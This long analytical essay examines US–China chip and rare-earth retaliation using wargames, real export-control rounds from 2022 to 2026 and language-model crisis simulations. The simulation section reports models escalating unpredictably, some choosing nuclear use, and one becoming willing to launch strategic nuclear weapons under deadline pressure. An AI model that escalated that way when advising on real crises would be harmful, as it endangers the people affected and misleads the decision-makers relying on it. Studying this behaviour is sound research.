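China can't answer a US chip ban in kind, because American AI companies don't buy their advanced chips from China. The nearest equivalent is to stop Taiwan from selling to them, as China does in RAND's scenario, enforcing the ban with ships and aircraft. That response would be much closer to war than a US licensing decision. Beijing could see it as proportionate while Washington saw it as a huge escalation.

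A race to AGI would make this reply more attractive, because it could slow the leader, while most other retaliation only punishes it. The effect would be gradual, because American data centres would keep the chips they had. A Chinese government would therefore gain little from it if it expected the United States to reach AGI within months, but more if it expected the race to last several years. China teams in *Intelligence Rising* sometimes moved on Taiwan mainly for compute, but few real governments would take that risk for a benefit that arrived after the race had ended.

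### Replies at another choke point

A target can also retaliate outside the sector under attack by withholding something else the sender needs. In MIT's game, China surprised the US team by cutting off basic chemicals and industrial materials, which matter less to technology policy than to factories and pharmacies. The game also showed that some industries, such as aircraft makers, had already found other suppliers, while others, such as drug companies, had not.

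In CSIS's May 2019 wargame, the China team discussed blocking rare-earth exports during a simulated dispute with Japan but decided that this was too harsh. China imposed export licensing on several rare earths in April 2025, so the players' restraint was a poor guide to its behavior. The players were all American. CSIS says they may have been biased toward the way US institutions make decisions, and that Chinese policymakers might have played differently.

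The Silverado exercise, which involved no gameplay, also drew attention to minerals. Silverado Policy Accelerator concluded that the United States and its allies depend on China most for critical minerals but currently have strong leverage in chips. It warned that this leverage will erode unless Washington both keeps the most advanced chipmaking technology from China and prevents China from dominating older kinds of chip. It argued that the United States can't wait until a conflict starts to use its economic leverage.

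Beijing's leverage may also decline over time. *Retaliation and Resilience*, a Rhodium Group study written with the Atlantic Council, suggests that Western efforts to move supply chains out of China could, over five years, reduce Beijing's capacity to retaliate. The growth of renminbi payment networks, however, would give it more ways to avoid financial sanctions. In principle, these trends give a Chinese government some reason to use its control over materials early and delay a financial conflict. Neither trend would matter much in an AGI crisis that lasted a year.

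Withholding export licences is the reply that would carry over most easily to an AI crisis. An official can do it the day after a chip ban, without knowing how close the other side is to AGI. As in the AI Futures Project's exercises, it is unclear whether shortages would hurt the right people. Medicine shortages would put more pressure on a president than idle car plants, because voters notice them sooner, but neither would stop an AI laboratory.

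The companies that would suffer the shortages are largely missing from these games. *GeoEconomics Wargame*, run by the crisis-exercise software company Conducttr, puts them at the centre. At a conference in Helsinki, forty players represented the solar, defence, battery and semiconductor industries, all dependent on a fictional rare metal called Avenenium. They could diversify, invest in alternatives, lobby for sanctions or discredit opponents in the press. Conducttr doesn't say what they chose, but the design is a useful reminder that a government facing retaliation would also face lobbying from its own industries, perhaps to lift the chip ban or to hit back harder.

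### Replies against allies

China's attempts to split the United States from its allies mostly failed. In MIT's game, the China team limited exports to allies that had imposed no sanctions, then threatened Europe over Ukraine. Both Europe and Japan ended up closer to Washington. In CSIS's May simulation, China encouraged boycotts of Japanese goods, and the European Union then joined the American and Japanese effort to screen investment.

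MIT's game is better evidence than CSIS's because it had players in the roles of other countries. In CSIS's game, the organisers spoke for Japan and the European Union, so the backlash was partly their own prediction. One of the US team's most effective moves in MIT's game was to offer allies more trade and investment while continuing to argue for wider sanctions.

In the CNAS trade game, the United States pressured its allies, and they did not turn to China. The Europe and North America teams offered to screen Chinese investment and tighten rules that let Chinese goods into their markets in exchange for relief from US tariffs. Kilcrease and Gertz think the teams probably saw depending less on China as in their own interest, doubted the appeal of the Chinese market, and did not want to annoy Washington while talks were going well. Vietnam turned to China after the US team refused it relief.

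But the cooperation against China was fragile. Halfway through the game, the organisers, playing President Trump, posted on social media that he wanted a "big, beautiful deal" with Beijing. The US team had to withdraw or pause its more severe measures, and the other teams stopped work on theirs until they knew what he meant. The US and China eventually reached a limited tariff deal that both regarded as short-term. The allies' measures against China ended up much weaker than the proposals they had discussed.

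Pressure on allies would probably work better for China in an AGI crisis than it did in these games, because China would need less from it. China has to break up a coalition to win a long trade war, but in a short race it may be enough for one ally to delay by a few months, for example if the Dutch government put off restricting the servicing of ASML's machines in China. Allies might also fear American control of AGI, which isn't at stake in trade games. But an ally that expected the United States to win the race would be reluctant to offend it. It is unclear from the evidence which concern would be stronger.

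### Waiting and bargaining

The China teams in CSIS's simulations often simply endured the pressure. In the March game, the US team tightened export controls on technology with military uses after the organisers announced a leaked Chinese plan to dominate the chip market. The China team offered concessions, including stronger patent law, and the US team briefly held off. After a report that a former Apple employee had stolen technology, the US team put twenty Chinese companies on the Entity List. The China players said this was the only US action that frightened them, but they did not immediately retaliate because they thought China could survive the controls and that doing so would harm its own industries.

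The China team had a reason for confidence that the US team didn't know about, because in the scenario Huawei was close to developing a chip that would reduce its dependence on imports. Waiting makes sense for a government that expects to need the country imposing the controls less in a year's time. The US team nevertheless suspected that Beijing was waiting until it was self-sufficient. This suspicion contributed to the Entity List decision, so waiting did not protect China from further pressure.

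Shortly before the final negotiation, the US team announced free-trade talks with Taiwan, hoping to gain a bargaining chip and provoke China into damaging its own reputation. The China team, which had been patient until then, limited the number of Chinese students going to American universities and opened an investigation of Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, for "accounting irregularities". Its members said later that they would have escalated further with more time. The team reacted more sharply to this announcement, which had little economic substance, than to a technology cut-off.

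Concessions could also make matters worse. In the May simulation, the China team announced that it would disclose its subsidies under World Trade Organization rules. The US team took this as weakness and responded with the import bans and sanctions on company heads. CSIS had used a simple model to predict that escalation would spiral if one side was willing to take risks and underestimated how much pain the other could bear. The game's time limit and mild penalties may also have encouraged escalation, since players largely ignored what the organisers told them about the costs of their actions.

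Students at George Mason University saw the same misjudgement in a more dangerous setting. The Schar Strategic Gaming Project's *Crisis Simulation* of 2026 began with a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan and had teams for China, Taiwan, Japan and the United States. The American and Japanese teams were cautious because neither knew what the other would do. The China team concluded that both would back down and kept pushing, until it faced serious retaliation and a cycle of escalation that it would have preferred to avoid. The designers meant the scenario to progress to an attack, so it provides little evidence of how likely an attack is, but it suggests that a mild response isn't necessarily safe.

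An AGI race would weaken China's case for waiting, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose US controls will cost China 4 units of growth. Economic retaliation would cost it 5 units of trade and investment and have an even chance of getting the controls lifted. China's expected loss is 4 if it waits and 5 plus half of 4, or 7, if it retaliates, so it waits, as CSIS's players did. Now add a 10 percent chance that the controls will make China lose the race, which its leaders count as a loss of 100. The expected loss becomes 4 + 10 = 14 for waiting and 5 plus half of 14, or 12, for retaliating, so China retaliates. It does so whenever the chance that the controls will make it lose the race is above 6 percent.

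A short race also gives economic retaliation less time to work. If its chance of success falls from 50 percent to 10, retaliation is worthwhile only when the chance of losing the race exceeds 46 percent. A government that estimated that chance at 20 percent would retaliate economically in a slow race but not in a fast one, where it would have to accept the danger, offer terms or find something quicker. A cyberattack on American data centres that cost 10 and had a 60 percent chance of removing the danger would have a total cost of 10 + 4 + 8 = 22, against 24 for waiting. With these numbers, a faster race makes economic retaliation less useful and leaves sabotage less costly than waiting. A somewhat costlier cyberattack would reverse the result, so deterrence matters a good deal.

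Offering terms might not work either. In both CSIS simulations, China was willing to bargain over intellectual property but not over its industrial policy, and a programme to build AGI would presumably be non-negotiable too. In MIT's game, China did not make its proposal until the third year. Chinese leaders would also have to judge the danger without seeing inside American laboratories, and on these figures their policy should differ depending on whether the chance of losing the race is 5 percent or 10 percent.

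Washington would have the same difficulty interpreting China's behavior. Players in CSIS's March game suspected that a quiet China was buying time, even though only market share was at stake. In a race for AGI, a Chinese government months from success and one hopelessly behind could both have reasons to say nothing about a new chip ban.

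## Experiments with human and language-model players

The economic-conflict wargames each ran once or twice, so nobody knows how often other players would have made the same choices. In an experiment, many groups face the same crisis, so researchers can count how often each choice is made. If they also vary a detail at random, such as how aggressively China behaves, they can attribute differences in the choices to that detail. Since 2023, researchers have run such experiments with national security experts and with large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which can replay a crisis hundreds of times at little cost. Most of these crises concern Taiwan or a border dispute, and economic measures are usually one option among many.

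### The Hoover and Stanford wargame

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment with human players. The latest version compares 214 national security experts, organised in 48 teams, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The experts and models played the same game separately. The sessions ran from August 2023 to November 2024, according to the archive entry *AI GONE AWRY Game* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas).

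Each team plays deputy cabinet officials advising the president in 2026. Chinese militia boats are crowding an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait and have fired on a US helicopter. In the first move, the team sets the rules for opening fire and decides how far to trust a new AI defence system that can pick targets and shoot by itself. The researchers randomly vary the system's accuracy and the crew's training.

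In the second move, every team learns that the system has fired on the militia boats and caused heavy Chinese casualties, regardless of what the team advised. China then either calls for calm and pulls its boats back or declares the seas around Taiwan its own internal waters. The team can choose any number of responses from a list that includes diplomacy, military action, cyber operations, "economic punishment" and "economic incentives".

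Lamparth and colleagues mostly report where the models' choices differed from the experts'. They don't report how many teams chose economic punishment or whether those teams also chose force. Their published response data could be used to work this out, but the answer might not be conclusive. If half of the 48 teams chose economic punishment, and 18 of those 24 also chose to attack, compared with 12 of the other 24, the gap would look large but narrowly miss the usual standard for statistical significance. Even a wider gap could mean only that hawkish teams select more options.

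The one economic result in the published comparisons comes from an earlier version of the paper, with 21 human teams and two models. The models chose economic incentives more often than the experts did, and they also more often chose to increase domestic defence production. In this game, offering China incentives makes more sense than punishing it, because an American weapon has just killed Chinese fishermen. The Americans would have no such reason to make amends in an AI crisis that starts with a Chinese research programme. A low rate of sanctions in this game would therefore be a poor guide to how often players would choose a chip ban.

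The first move offered no economic options, so it is also hard to say how the misfire changed players' views of economic pressure. Lamparth and colleagues instead measure whether teams became more aggressive. Of the human teams that de-escalated in the first move, 65 percent were aggressive in the second, compared with 94 percent of those that were already aggressive in the first. For GPT-4o, the figures were 86 and 100 percent.

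Lamparth and colleagues define "aggressive" very broadly. Every second-move option except diplomacy and economic incentives counts as aggressive, even gathering intelligence at home. Economic punishment counts as much as invasion, so a team that chooses diplomacy and sanctions gets the same score as one that chooses diplomacy and an attack. They say the classification is subjective and use it only to compare players, which is reasonable, but it can't show whether sanctions replaced force.

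The game's briefing slides, Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation*, allow players to use every economic and financial tool the government has but require them to plan for seven days. Freezing a bank's assets can hurt within a week but a chip ban can't, so a team that chose economic punishment was probably trying to send a signal or inflict economic harm rather than deny China a capability.

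The models add less evidence than the number of simulated games suggests. Lamparth and colleagues asked each model to write out the discussion within a team of six, and the simulated players hardly ever disagreed. Describing all six as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no statistically significant difference to what they chose. Eighty games played by one model are therefore closer to one player answering eighty times than to eighty teams. Longer simulated discussions also led the models to choose more actions, so sanctions and force would appear together more often even if they were unrelated.

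### Two councils in one Taiwan crisis

In December 2023, George Mason University's National Security Institute adapted the Hoover scenario to compare human and language-model players more closely. A council of nine people with government or legal experience and a council played entirely by GPT-4 handled the same crisis in parallel (Jaffer and Jones 2024, *Artificial Instinct*). Institute staff played China against both. The exercise assumed that the president accepted each council's recommendations.

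| Turn | Human council | GPT-4 council | China team's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allows lethal force, if necessary, to reach a stranded US destroyer | Allows defensive fire only; seeks high-level talks | Moves to block trade routes to Tokyo and Manila; cyberattacks on Taiwan |
| 2 | Threatens to escort merchant ships; orders a covert cyberattack on Chinese jamming | Sanctions individual commanders; restricts some trade | Embargo on $145 billion of electronics exports to the US; a laser disables a US satellite |
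| 3 | Sanctions whole sectors of China's economy and Xi Jinping himself; threatens to cut off a major bank; orders escorts if the blockade continues | Plans to cushion the embargo; raises military readiness | Withdraws its forces in the human game; in the GPT-4 game, seizes the Kinmen and Matsu islands and keeps up a blockade |

The human council imposed much wider sanctions than GPT-4 did, and later, after it had authorised lethal force, threatened naval escorts and ordered a cyberattack. The sanctions were retaliation for a Chinese embargo, and the council intended them to be far larger than the embargo. It pursued force and economic pressure in parallel, and neither seems to have led to the other. GPT-4 did impose mild sanctions before it raised military readiness, but Chinese troops gathered opposite the two islands between those two steps.

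China's embargo is also weak evidence about how a target responds to sanctions. The China team imposed the same embargo on both councils, although only GPT-4's council had sanctioned anyone, and the team said it did so because the US Navy had not left.

China backed down against the human council, which used heavy sanctions, and attacked when facing the GPT-4 council, which used light ones. The players' debriefs suggest that China was responding to each council's apparent willingness to fight rather than to its sanctions. The China team concluded that the humans were willing to fight and that GPT-4 wanted to avoid it, and GPT-4 raised its readiness too late to change that impression. The human council had privately decided not to defend the two islands, but its threat to defend Taiwan itself, together with the escorts, deterred China.

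Even this modest conclusion rests on one run. The China players were American, and Jaffer and Jones acknowledge that these players were not fully separated from the human council and had some contact with its meetings. The players could therefore judge the humans' resolve directly, but they saw only a list of recommendations from GPT-4. GPT-4 also left many of its questionnaires unfinished, and nobody asked it to explain its choices in detail. The run is evidence for the accompaniment reading, but it can't show how common that pattern is.

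### Do language models escalate?

Several studies use language models instead of humans to play rival governments. The best known, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, is from early 2024. According to *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the researchers tested five off-the-shelf models and scored their actions. All the models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the models responded to one another over fourteen simulated days by choosing from 27 preset options, from negotiating to starting a conflict. None became less aggressive over a simulation.

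Those models are now several generations old, and later results conflict. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) put models through three geopolitical scenarios, one of them about trade, and found that they chose to escalate once in more than 700 decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, and threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Real American sanction threats between 1975 and 1994 were more successful, but they concerned trade and the environment, where far less was at stake.

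League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the design of the game may explain much of the difference. They placed two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis and let the models write their own moves and set their own goals. The states found ways out of the crisis, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. When they then gave that state the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the game went nuclear. They ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether the objective or something else explains the contrast with Payne's results.

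If they are right, it matters for any simulation of an AI race, because players in a race have an objective. A designer who instructs one model to reach AGI first may be causing aggression that then looks like a finding of the simulation. Human players may also be more aggressive because they know that the point of the game is to win.

Payne's results also suggest that time pressure matters. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of its eight games with one. Payne describes it as seeming passive when it had unlimited time but becoming willing to launch strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline threatened it with defeat. A government that expects its rival to reach AGI within the year faces a similar deadline. But Payne simulated nuclear crises between states loosely modelled on the Cold War, and three models are a small sample.

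### Where the scales put sanctions

These studies measure escalation by scoring moves on a scale whose designers decide in advance where economic pressure belongs.

| Exercise | What a player can choose at one time | Where economic measures rank |
|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and colleagues | Any number of options | Economic punishment counts the same as an attack |
| Jaffer and Jones | Any number of options | Sanctions and trade cuts come near the top of a list that ends in nuclear strikes; no scores |
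| Payne | One action | Two kinds of sanctions at 20 and 30, just below military posturing at 40 |
| Solopova and colleagues | One economic, one security and one political action | The same six levels of severity for all three kinds |

Payne's ladder is a 30-option version of Kahn's. The models saw descriptions of the options but not their numbers, so the numbering couldn't have led them to treat sanctions as mild. It still affects how their behaviour looks afterwards, because moving from sanctions to military posturing counts as going up the ladder and the reverse counts as going down. George Mason's human council threatened escorts first and added sweeping sanctions a turn later. On Payne's ladder the sanctions would count as a step down, although the council meant them to raise the pressure on China.

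Measuring escalation on a ladder like this assumes that sanctions are a lower rung than force. A player who simply picked a harsher action every turn would use sanctions before strikes in every game where both appeared, even though the sanctions caused nothing. A finding that models "move from sanctions to force" would be true of this player but would not show whether sanctions make force more likely. Payne's main findings concern nuclear use, deception and how well models read their opponents, and do not answer that question. He has published the full results, though, so a researcher could compare what happened after a sanctions turn with what happened after other turns at a similar point in a crisis.

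The list given to George Mason's players has a similar problem. It runs from diplomacy through sanctions on officials to a complete cut-off of trade with China, followed by intelligence collection by satellite. A complete cut-off would do enormous damage to both economies, while satellites watch the Taiwan Strait every day. Players reading down the list could easily think that ending all trade is milder than collecting intelligence by satellite.

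In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, the same briefings and menus of options as groups of students in four crisis simulations. One simulation is set during a trade war in late 2025. Players represent the United States, China, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea or Australia, and their options include cuts to chip exports, graded by severity. The researchers avoid ranking one kind of measure below another.

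Across the simulations, economic choices were slightly more severe than security choices, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and the students' choices also became somewhat more severe. The models matched the students' choices less often in the second round, in 16 to 33 percent of decisions depending on the model, compared with 25 to 54 percent in the first.

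These simulations cannot show whether sanctions came before force, because each player must choose one economic, one security and one political action in every round. Players cannot impose sanctions instead of a military measure, so the rules make different kinds of pressure rise together. The human evidence is also thin. In the trade-war simulation, one group of students played each of the six governments, so the students made only six economic choices a round, one of them for China. In their economic choices, Claude, Mistral and Qwen stressed sanctions and supply-chain measures, whereas the students, ChatGPT and Gemini leaned towards coordinating with partners.

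A better test would give players a menu with sanctions and export bans in half of the games, and the same menu without them in the other half. If players used force more often without the economic options, sanctions would have been a substitute for force in the other games. If they used it less often, sanctions would look like a step towards it. League and Dawson already propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying the goals and whether players choose from a menu, and adding this comparison would take little extra work. The results would still apply only to that model because, as they point out, repeating a game makes the result more precise without removing the model's bias.

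### Economic pressure from a simulated target

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a second George Mason exercise, held in November 2025, in which ChatGPT played Russia, the coercing side, against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers. The crisis concerned a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT, in a single response, sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, protested to the UN Security Council, released staged footage and began deniable underwater operations. Wolfe notes that the model moved pressure between domains instead of climbing a single escalation ladder.

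The crisis covered about 24 hours, so the oil ban could not have caused a shortage before the game ended. It mattered first as a signal, like a rare-earth restriction announced on the day of a chip ban. The instructions, which included a penalty for risking NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home, also shaped the outcome. Experts on Russia thought the result was calmer and more methodical than the Kremlin tends to be. Some participants felt that the pressure continued whatever NATO did, which would make the exercise a poor test of how a target responds to any particular move.

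*GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for policy analysis by AI, contains the simulation closest to a chip crisis. In a scenario about the American chip controls of 2022, two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, played thirteen actors, including the American and Chinese governments, Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers and AI labs, TSMC and the European Union. Most actors settled on adjusting the controls, but the simulated Chinese government and Taiwan preferred to keep them. The Chinese government could present the controls as a reason for China to become self-reliant, and Taiwan's security depends on its chip plants staying indispensable. None of the 77 coalitions the actors formed had members from both the American and the Chinese side. Western actors pooled money for plants that excluded China, while Chinese actors set up national chip funds.

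In games with human players, the target hardly ever welcomes the ban, although the China team in CSIS's 2019 simulation came close when it decided it could outlast American controls. The agents, however, may have been repeating published accounts of Chinese policy, because each received a profile built from its real counterpart's documented record and both models date from well after 2022. League and Dawson saw something similar in Napoleonic wargames, where the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the game. Self-reliance also takes years to bring benefits, so a short race to AGI would give Beijing much less reason to welcome the loss of its chips.

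## What followed real chip controls and rare-earth restrictions, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022, Washington and Beijing have gone through roughly six rounds of restriction and reply. These rounds provide a check on what players did in the games, where language models imitated the Chinese government's response to a chip ban. The actual government took nine months to answer the first sweeping American controls with an export restriction of its own, and one day to answer a later set.

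### Slow answers, then quick ones

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* recounts that Washington presented the controls as a limit on China's military, while Beijing saw them as economic coercion meant to hold back Chinese technology. China complained to the World Trade Organization that December but did not restrict its own exports in response until July 2023, when it announced export licensing requirements for gallium and germanium.

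One reason for the delay is that Beijing had little practice with export controls. Until 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment, it mostly punished trading partners by quietly blocking their goods, such as Norwegian salmon in 2010 and Australian wine in 2021. Blocking imports was a poor response to US limits on chip sales.

Washington tightened the chip controls in October 2023, and within days Beijing announced licensing for graphite. Later that year it banned exports of the machinery for making rare-earth magnets. The Carnegie analysts think that Beijing used the early licences to learn where its minerals went and which industries needed them. If so, its mild replies in 2023 were partly preparation for harsher ones.

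On 2 December 2024 the United States extended its controls again. The next day China banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to American buyers, using regulations that had come into force on 1 December. Neither government made concessions in any of these rounds.

### The exchanges of 2025

China imposed its April 2025 rare-earth controls in response to tariffs rather than chip controls. President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world on 2 April, and two days later Beijing required licences to export seven rare earths. The rule covered buyers in every country, and exports slowed at once.

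The dispute spread to chips in May. On 12 May the two governments agreed to cut tariffs for ninety days. The next day the Commerce Department issued guidance warning companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break US export rules. Chinese customs figures show that magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, so CSIS probably overstates what happened when it reports that China then stopped rare-earth exports entirely. Car factories outside China did run short of magnets.

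The United States responded by requiring licences for chip-design software and for ethane, a raw material for plastics with no clear bearing on national security. It also suspended existing licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. In June, China promised to issue rare-earth licences, and the United States lifted the new controls. The United States also agreed to license exports of Nvidia's H20, a weaker AI chip whose sale it had blocked in April, and promised, at least implicitly, not to impose new export controls on China.

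The United States gave up more in June than China did. It had justified its chip controls as a way to deny China technology for national security reasons, but it loosened one of them to end a Chinese punishment. China only stopped delaying paperwork, and it could resume the delays at any time.

On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries of the listed companies. Camba (2026) notes in *The Burn and the Choke* that Beijing retaliated ten days later. It added more rare earths to its control list and claimed the right to license foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths, much as Washington does with foreign chips made with American technology. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and suspended both sets of measures for a year. Each side was then roughly back where it had been in September, except that Trump agreed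 in December to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20.

### An uneasy truce in 2026

Allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China was the largest American concession of the period, but Beijing mostly declined it. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* describes the rule that took effect in January 2026. Washington would judge export applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Sales to China could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers, an outside laboratory had to test the chips, and those passing through the United States faced a 25 percent tariff.

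Ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, received American approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing restricted imports to steer them towards domestic processors. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal". The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that the buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

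By November about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, while several large Chinese internet companies had obtained around 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its licensed chips of that generation to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia gave no reason and had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter.

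China's April 2025 licensing rule still covers seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in high-performance magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Shipments remain far below their level before the trade war, according to *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, a Reuters report reposted by HeadTopics. China has suspended only the wider controls of October 2025, and on 9 November 2026 it extended that suspension by just two months.

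Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September. Their meetings produced joint bodies for trade and investment, a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They also agreed to improve communication about AI risks, which Axios reported in September would include a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue.

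On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced a rule against renting chips. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips had been using them remotely in data centres abroad. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that such access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. If Washington cut off all of that access, China would have to expand its remaining capacity by a third to make up the loss.

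According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, with some exemptions. They also need one for any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million points of "total processing performance". An H200 scores about 15,800 on that measure, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, a small cluster by current standards.

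The next day, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But a week later the ministry extended its suspension of the ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). By 1 December it had imposed no new measures.

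Beijing had reasons to wait. Data centres already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the rule will do little damage before mid-February. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero calls Trump "Xi's best option". She thinks Xi's team should negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's team and hold off on new rare-earth controls, because they would end the truce. The short extensions also allow Beijing to retaliate in January by letting its waivers lapse.

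| Move | Answer | Time to answer | Who gave ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip and equipment controls, October 2022 | Chinese licensing of gallium and germanium | Nine months | Neither |
| Tighter US controls, October 2023 | Chinese licensing of graphite | Three days | Neither |
| Further US controls, December 2024 | Chinese ban on sales of several minerals to the US | One day | Neither at first; China suspended the ban in November 2025 |
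| US tariffs, April 2025, then guidance on Huawei's chips, May | Rare-earth licensing, then a near-halt in magnet exports; US limits on design software and ethane | Two days for the licensing | Both in June, the US more |
| US rule on subsidiaries, September 2025 | Wider Chinese rare-earth controls | Ten days | Both, a month after the US rule |
| US rule on remote access, November 2026 | Chinese threat of countermeasures | One day for the threat | Neither by 1 December |

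### Sanctions on AI companies

Officials from several agencies approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than a hundred other companies to the Entity List in 2025, but the Trump administration did not list them. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that it held back to avoid friction with Beijing. Game players, by contrast, often treat sanctions on a Chinese AI company as one of the easier moves. The Biden administration had used the list much more freely. Its Commerce Department listed 154 Chinese companies in 2023 and 264 in 2024, compared with an average of ten a year in 2014–2018, though CSIS notes that many of the Biden-era listings were for helping Russia evade controls.

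In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and any tools built on its open-source code, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). DeepSeek may lose Western customers as a result, but the order doesn't restrict its access to chips.

On 23 November, the Commerce Department took a more direct measure and put seven Southeast Asian businesses on the Entity List. They included Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex and Megaspeed, a cloud company that US officials suspect of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. The department cited a risk of diversion but did not identify a specific violation by Apex, and Alibaba denied any, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

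Experts disagree about what the listing does. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, noted that the department had left out a designation extending the ban to chips made abroad. Because Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, he concluded that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's purchases of them. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and that the listing means officials will presumably refuse a licence. If so, the omission matters only for weaker chips. In a simulation, few facilitators would know to ask a US team which designation it meant.

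Courts can also block sanctions, which rarely happens in games. In October 2026 a federal judge blocked some restrictions that followed from the Pentagon naming Alibaba as a company supporting China's military.

### Military activity

None of the six rounds led to fighting between Chinese and American forces or to an attack on Taiwan. China held several large exercises around the island in these years, but their timing mostly followed Taiwanese politics. The August 2022 exercise followed US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei and came two months before the first chip controls. The May 2024 exercise followed President Lai Ching-te's inauguration, and the October 2024 exercise followed a speech he gave. The April 2025 exercise began the day before Trump announced his tariffs.

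The Chinese military move closest in time to the controls was a large naval deployment in December 2024, a week after the new US controls and China's mineral ban. But a deployment of that size takes more than a week to prepare, and Lai had just returned from a trip through Hawaii and Guam that Beijing had condemned. A slower effect is harder to rule out. Taiwan counted about 1,700 Chinese military aircraft in its air defence zone in 2023 and about 3,000 in 2024, while the chip controls were tightening, though most of the increase came after Lai took office.

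China's dispute with Japan fits the accompaniment reading, in which economic and military pressure run side by side. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. In December Tokyo accused Chinese fighters of aiming fire-control radar at Japanese aircraft. In January 2026 Beijing restricted exports of goods with military uses to Japan, and CSIS reports that rare-earth shipments fell 78 percent in the first two months. The military incident came before the export restriction, and both seem to have come from the quarrel over Taiwan.

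Some China teams in *Intelligence Rising* moved against Taiwan for its compute. Nothing comparable has happened in four years of real controls, which suggests that the game makes such moves look more likely than they are in an ordinary year. But this is weak evidence about a year in which AGI seems close, which is what the game simulates. Neither government indicated in any of the six rounds that it expected the other to reach AGI within months.

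Six peaceful rounds are also a small sample. If each had carried a 10 percent chance of leading to the use of force, all six would still have passed peacefully about 53 percent of the time. Even this calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the rounds as alike. They differed widely, and the four years are mostly evidence about the risk in disputes over tariffs and market share.

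The November 2026 round came closest to a dispute about AGI. The rule's term for the chips it covers is "advanced Super Intelligence" items. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as protection for "America's lead in the AI race". US policymakers have also discussed restricting Chinese AI models since the Chinese company Moonshot narrowed the gap with American models in July. So far, Washington has responded to its shrinking lead with more economic measures.

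### Whose choke point will last

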